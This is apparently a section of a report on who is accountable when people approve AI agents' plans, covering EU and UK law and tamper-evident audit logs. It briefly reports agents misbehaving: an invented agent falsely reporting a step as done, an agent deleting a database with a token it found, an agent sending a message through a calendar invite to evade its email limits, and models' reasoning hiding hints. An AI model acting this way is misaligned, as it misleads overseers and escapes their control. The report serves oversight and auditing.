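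People who suffer harm may also be able to claim compensation from the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone, a third party's carelessness does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, even if it contributed to the injury, so a developer could not pay a patient less because a hospital employee had clicked "approve" too quickly. But only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover data used for professional purposes, so it would not help a company like PocketOS that loses its database. Such a company has to rely mainly on its contract with the supplier, which may put most of the risk on the customer.

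An approval can still have legal effects. It can turn an automated decision into a human one if the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. It may also show that the deployer knew about a risk. Suppose a plan stated "if this assumption is false, branch appointments will move by five hours", and the clinic's manager approved it without checking. The clinic would have a weaker complaint against its supplier than if the assumption had been hidden. The approver may also face personal consequences, such as dismissal or, for a doctor, a complaint to the licensing board.

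Moral responsibility depends on more than who approved the plan. Sterz, Langer and others argue that effective oversight requires sufficient power over the system, access to the relevant facts and fitting intentions. They think an overseer who meets these conditions is morally responsible for the result. If so, a company that gives a reviewer 20 seconds and an outdated record cannot shift much responsibility to the reviewer by getting their approval.

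With agents, responsibility may be spread even more widely. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research, concludes that responsibility is shared by developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none of them alone can make an agent reliable (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The PocketOS deletion, for example, involved a model, a coding tool, a hosting company and a customer who had created the token.

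### Approving a plan instead of a decision

None of these rules specifies what legal effect a person's approval of an agent's plan has. Article 14 of the AI Act refers to a system's "output" and "operation". A plan could count as an output, in which case the overseer must be able to disregard or override it. But outside biometric identification, the article doesn't require anyone to approve an output before the system acts on it. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI", but as a category in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. Lauber-Rönsberg lists oversight of more autonomous agents among the questions still to be discussed.

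Data protection law raises a different problem, because one plan can contain thousands of decisions. Suppose a British clinic asks an agent to free up appointments, and the agent proposes to cancel the bookings of patients who seem unlikely to attend. The manager approves the plan, and the agent then assesses 3,000 patients and cancels 200 appointments. If a cancellation significantly affects a patient's care, it would probably count as a solely automated decision under the ICO's draft, because the manager approved the method without considering any individual patient.

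The answer could be different if the plan were to cancel the next booking of anyone who had missed three in a row. Under the ICO's draft, a system does not make a decision when it merely applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. But here the agent wrote the rule and the manager only agreed to it, and the draft does not address whether that counts as a person setting the rule. If it does, companies could avoid the test by having agents propose rules for a manager to approve, and the manager's review of the plan would be the only human check on the decisions that follow.

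The ICO may address some of this in its code. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator asked companies about agents' security and logging, and about who counts as the controller when an agent acts.

Most of these rules would not apply to the New York clinic's migration even if the clinic were in Europe. Moving appointment records is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so Article 14 would not require the manager to read the twelve steps. Article 22 would not require it either, because converting a time from UTC is not a decision about a patient. But the GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, so the clinic would be responsible for the branch's wrong appointment times whether or not the manager had read the plan.

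## Audit trails: what to record and what records can prove

When the branch's patients start arriving five hours early, the clinic has to find out whether the manager approved a faulty plan or the agent departed from a sound one. People's memories may not settle this, since a plan can go through several versions in an afternoon. An audit trail can settle it if someone recorded the right things at the time and no one has changed them since.

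### What to record

A useful audit trail records what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw, who approved which version, what the agent then did, what changed along the way, and the evidence for each change. A log entry that reads "plan approved, 14:09" contains hardly any of this.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud service, recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the operation under review, the decision, any escalation, and the times of the request and the response. It also recommends that, before sending the request, companies store the material the decision will be based on. Otherwise an investigator may know that the reviewer approved the operation but not what information the reviewer saw.

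The following record is a made-up example. The contractor has phoned the branch and corrected step 7, so version 2 of the plan converts only the main clinic's 31,200 appointments and leaves the branch's 8,800 unchanged.

| Field | Entry for 3 March | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Version 1, 13:20, hash 5b07…: convert all appointment times from UTC | Approval system |
| Evidence | Phone call with the branch's receptionist, 13:40: the branch enters local time | Contractor |
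| Change | Version 2, 13:55, hash c91e…: convert the main clinic's times only | Approval system |
| Shown to the reviewer | Copy of the screen: all twelve steps of version 2, with the change to step 7 highlighted | Approval system |
| Approval | Manager's account opened version 2 (hash c91e…) at 14:02 and approved it at 14:09 | Approval system |
| Permission | Migration agent may write to the new database until 18:00 | Approval system |
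| Reported action | "Step 7 complete", 15:31 | Agent's software |
| Observed action | Migration agent's account changed 40,000 appointment times, 15:31 | New database |

The last two rows show the error. The agent reported that it had finished step 7, but the database shows that the agent converted every appointment, as version 1 had instructed. So the manager approved a sound plan and the agent didn't follow it.

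Without the hash, a short code that identifies one exact text, the clinic could not be sure which version of step 7 the manager had approved. If the database had recorded only "appointments updated", the entry would fit both versions. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds this kind of gap in a draft internet standard for agent identity, whose minimum record includes the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

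Zhao also distinguishes an agent's settings from the record of a run. An "approval required" setting shows what the agent could do, but not whether anyone approved anything. A more useful trail keeps the approved plan with the evidence of its execution, as Felder and colleagues do in Waypoint, so a reader can compare each commitment with the result.

### Hashes and chains

Someone could still edit the record later, perhaps to make it look as if the manager had approved version 1. Engineers can make a log *tamper-evident*, which means that such an edit leaves a visible inconsistency, but this does not prevent the edit.

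The basic tool is a hash function, *H*, which turns data of any length into a code of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash protects one file. To protect the order of a whole log, each entry's hash can include the hash of the entry before it:

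h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the content of entry *i*, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the log has eight entries and someone changes the fifth:

1. The stored h(5) no longer matches the text of entry 5.
2. The editor can replace h(5) with a new hash, but the stored h(6) was the result of a calculation with the old one, so now h(6) is wrong.
3. Correcting h(6) makes h(7) wrong, and correcting h(7) makes h(8) wrong.

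aiAuthZ, a system that controls what agents may do, keeps a hash chain in which each row has a sequence number. A checking program recalculates the hashes from the start and reports the first break. The sequence numbers help it distinguish a missing row from an altered one (*aiAuthZ*, 2026).

### Why an outsider needs the latest hash

An editor who controls the whole log can recalculate h(5) to h(8) and produce a consistent chain. A computer can recalculate a million entries in seconds. An insider can also delete the last three entries. *BioFirewall* (2026) points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so the shortened log looks like one that never had more entries.

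The remedy is to give an outside party the latest hash and the number of entries. The clinic might email both to its accountant every evening. If anyone then changes an entry made before the email, the recalculated hash won't match the accountant's copy. The insider can still rewrite anything added since the last email, so hourly emails would protect better than daily ones.

Some designs publish the latest hash on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that they do this because, if the operator alone keeps the log, everyone else still has to trust the operator. The clinic probably doesn't need a blockchain, but it does need someone to keep the hash who wouldn't help the clinic's staff replace it.

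### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against a hash chain can take a lot of data. If a patient's lawyer asks for proof that entry 3 belongs to a log of a million entries, and the accountant holds only the last hash, the clinic has to supply data for every entry after entry 3.

A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The clinic hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. With eight entries, the clinic can prove that entry 3 belongs by supplying three hashes: that of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The lawyer hashes entry 3, combines and hashes the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the root the accountant holds.

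Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) describes the best-known use of such trees, Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites. Anyone can also check that a newer version of one of these logs still contains all of the older one.

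The lawyer sees only one entry and a few hashes, which protects other patients to some extent. But if an entry contains only a name and an appointment time, someone could hash a patient's name with every possible time and see which hash matches. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

### Why the agent must not be the only writer

Hashes protect a log entry only after it has been written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a hash-based logging system, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The system can show that nobody altered the events it received, but it cannot guarantee that it received every event.

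The software around a model, called the harness, carries out the model's requests and usually also writes the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false records in 28 runs. It left out a model reply in half of the runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other half. The chain passed verification all 28 times because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

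Records can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, rejects any reply that contains several tool requests, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 records in one set of runs lacked requests that the model had made, though they looked complete and orderly. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

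Careful reading can't reliably reveal whether someone has altered a record. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people to identify the altered copies. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the untouched ones. By majority vote, three human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the untouched ones. The records were still useful for diagnosing software faults. The models could name the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, but in at most 17% when they had only the final code.

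A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. They compared it with the harness's own record to find omissions (entries only in the ledger) and inventions (entries only in the harness's record). On runs for which they had fixed the rules beforehand, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

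In a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) calls the harness the "natural home" for logging because every action passes through it. That justifies keeping a log there, but not relying on that log alone. In the clinic example, the database provides a second record by counting the changed appointments, regardless of what the agent reports.

A second writer also has to cover every route to the action. Anthropic's submission describes an agent without email access that sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The mail server's log would be an accurate and complete record of email but would not contain that message.

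### Proving a claim or disproving it

Zhao gives an invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The example uses three records: the agent's log, the mail server's log and the log of an authorisation server, which issues permissions. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had clicked to confirm, but the authorisation server had no approval for that recipient and attachment. The firm's policy accepts only approvals from that server, so if the authorisation log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim.

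To support the claim, the firm has to match every external email in the period with an approval. When part of the authorisation log is lost, Zhao calls the affected emails "undecidable", because their approvals may have been in the lost part. Elsewhere in the case, the agent's signed log lists three emails while the mail server lists four. The signature is valid, but the fourth email could have come from the agent or from a person using the same account.

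Zhao therefore wants organisations to specify five things before anyone looks at the logs: the policy, the period, the records, who writes them and the decision rule. For the clinic, "a person approved the migration" is too vague to check, but an auditor can use the records to check the claim that "the manager approved the exact version of every step that changed appointment times on 3 March".

### Identity when several agents act for one person

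In Zhao's fourth email, the agent and its users shared an account, so nobody could have told their actions apart. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people often share their passwords with agents. If the clinic's manager did this, the database would record the agent's changes to 40,000 appointments as the manager's. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity, passwords and permissions, linked to the person or system that runs it.

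Access tokens, which programs use like passwords, cause a similar problem. With many common kinds, anyone who holds the token can use it, as PocketOS's agent did with one it found in an unrelated file. The record then shows which token was used but not who used it. Some newer kinds also require proof that the program using the token is the one it was issued to.

Keeping an audit trail gets harder when agents delegate. The clinic's manager might instruct a planning agent, which hands the copying to a second agent and the text messages to a third. Anthropic's submission lists questions the industry has not settled, such as which permissions the second agent inherits from the first and whether it may pass the first agent's passwords to a third.

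A sensible rule is that each handover can only narrow the permissions. The planning agent may write to the entire new database, the copying agent only to the appointments table, and the messaging agent may only read phone numbers and times. A log entry would then name the full line of authority, such as "copying agent, for planning agent, for manager, under approval 17". NIST describes technical specifications, still in development, for passing on permissions in this way. They would help the clinic trace who delegated what, but not decide who was at fault.

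### Flight recorders and trading records

Aviation has had to solve some of these problems. An airliner's flight data recorder stores at least the last 25 hours of instrument readings and does not depend on the pilots' account of what they did. The cockpit voice recorder has often kept only two hours. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the voice recorder kept running and overwrote the sound of the accident. Congress has since ordered a move to 25 hours. A company that deletes its agents' logs after a few days also risks losing the evidence it needs, because an error like the clinic's might take weeks to notice.

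The voice recorder also let investigators of the Air France 447 crash hear that the pilots did not understand what the aircraft was doing. A log of their control movements would have been much weaker evidence of this, and a click on "approve" is even weaker evidence of what a reviewer understood.

Securities trading offers a closer comparison, because automated systems place many of the orders. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators took almost five months to publish an account of it. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the securities exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokers, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records each order's creation, every change to it, and its cancellation or execution. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, both report it, so if one fails to,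 the records don't match. The rules also require synchronised clocks, which the clinic needs too, because a database clock that runs two hours slow could make an action appear to come before its approval.

The comparisons with airlines and brokers have limits. Regulators could prescribe one format for trades because an order has a fairly standard set of details, whereas an agent might edit a calendar in one step and a database in the next. The law also requires airlines and brokers to keep records, and independent investigators can demand access to them. Most companies that use agents have neither a legal duty to keep such records nor an outside investigator who can demand them.

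### Volume, retention and privacy

Storing everything is often affordable, but nobody can read it all. The log for the question about presidents' birthplaces came to 7,230 words. A company that ran 1,000 such jobs a day would produce over seven million words daily, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 480 hours to get through each day's logs. Passi and Singh note that the information is usually scattered across plans, tool requests, stored memory and messages, and that even the full record may not show why an agent relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy. AI monitors can select entries for people to read, although those tested on AgentMonBench often missed the decision that mattered.

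A detailed log also creates a second copy of sensitive data. The clinic's trail could contain patients' names and appointments, and the screen copy could reveal more than the manager needed to see. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to decide the claim. The database could record appointment numbers and the old and new times, but not names.

Deleting old entries would break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and calculating each row's hash from a digest (itself a hash) of the content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the row so that the chain still verifies, and adds an entry recording the erasure. An auditor can then confirm that someone approved an action on a certain date, but can no longer read all the details.

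Keeping records longer helps investigators but increases the harm from a leak. Cigna's denial of Nick van Terheyden's blood test stood for seven months before an independent doctor overruled it, and Robodebt ran for about four years. The clinic might keep patient details until it has checked the migration, and keep the plan versions, approvals and counts for several years.

### Logging duties and standards

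Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs for high-risk systems:

- Article 12 requires a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The events have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
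- Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers, also with a minimum of six months.

Like the oversight duties, these do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 12 specifies a minimum set of records only for remote biometric identification, and that set includes the identity of the people who verified each match. It does not require other systems to record who approved an output or what they saw. Zhao objects that a system could satisfy Article 12 without keeping the records needed to check a particular claim. The six-month minimum would also have run out before van Terheyden won his appeal.

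ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, may provide more detail. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and a way of organising the information, for use alongside a risk management system. The international and European standards bodies voted in parallel on a draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), until February 2026. Zhao reports that the final draft went to a ballot on 28 August and that a separate European logging standard was awaiting approval in late September.

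In the United States, NIST has concentrated on identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked companies how agents could log their "actions and intent" in a form nobody can secretly change, and how to link an agent's action to a person's authorisation. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In October, NIST followed its August blog post with another, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

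NIST plans to demonstrate a working design and publish a practical guide. The project is still collecting comments, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) Companies that deploy agents today therefore have to decide for themselves what to record.

### What an intact record cannot prove

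The clinic's record shows that someone used the manager's account to approve version 2 after it had been open for seven minutes, but not that the manager read or understood step 7. NIST warns that people who click "allow" by habit undermine *non-repudiation*, the assurance that a person cannot later deny having authorised something. The manager could truthfully admit to clicking and still deny having made a decision.

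An agent's stated reasons are also weak evidence. AWS suggests storing the agent's reasoning for the reviewer, and NIST's question about "intent" implies a similar record. But Passi and Singh warn that these accounts are often inaccurate or incomplete, and sometimes deceptive, in ways that are hard to detect. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by giving several models questions that contained hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a log can prove only that the model produced the explanation.

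A reviewer can still use stated reasons to decide what to check. If the agent writes that it converted the branch's times because a settings file specifies UTC, the contractor can open the file and phone the branch. The explanation is useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its decision.

A complete and accurate trail can also omit the cause of a failure. Suppose the contractor had never phoned the branch. The manager would have approved version 1, the agent would have followed it exactly, the database would have confirmed all 40,000 changes, and every hash would have verified. But the branch's habit of entering local time would be missing from the record, because nobody who knew about it took part.

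### Testing the reviewer

To know whether its reviewers catch bad plans, an organisation has to test the reviewers, for example by planting faults. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. A company could occasionally add a false assumption to a plan and record whether the reviewer objects, while ensuring that the faulty plan can't run even if the reviewer approves it.

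Planted faults have to be rare to be realistic. If one in 200 plans contains a planted fault, a reviewer who sees 5,000 plans a year would face only 25 tests. Pooling results from several reviewers gives a more reliable estimate of how often the team catches faults, but it can hide one person who approves everything.

Somebody has to write convincing faults and keep them secret, and refused test plans use up reviewers' time. Reviewers may resent the tests or learn to recognise their style. Managers might also excuse a real miss by claiming afterwards that it was a test. The company can prevent this by hashing the list of planted faults beforehand and giving the hash to the outside party that holds the log's latest hash.

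*Time per decision* is easy to record, but it mainly identifies the worst reviews. A 600-word plan takes over two minutes to read at ordinary speed, so a reviewer who approves it after eight seconds has not read it all. A longer time is weak evidence of a careful review, because a reviewer who took seven minutes may have been on the phone. The system should also record when the reviewer opened the plan, since the time from request to response includes time in the queue. If an employer sets a minimum time, reviewers can leave the page open and do something else. Timing every decision is also a form of staff surveillance, which may make people less willing to admit mistakes.

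*Reversal rates* measure how often someone later overturns a decision. They can mislead when few people appeal, as with UnitedHealth. A company gets a better estimate if a second reviewer rechecks a random sample of approvals as well as the refusals.

Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 plans and refuses 50. The second reviewer agrees with 40 of the refusals and finds 3 faulty plans in a random sample of 100 approvals. About 30 faulty plans probably got through in total, so the catch rate is about 57%:

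40 / (40 + 30) ≈ 0.57

Even after 150 extra reviews, the sample contains so few faults that the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 80%. The estimate will also be too high if the second reviewer misses the same faults as the first, so someone with different knowledge, such as the branch's receptionist, should do some of the rechecking for plans like the clinic's.
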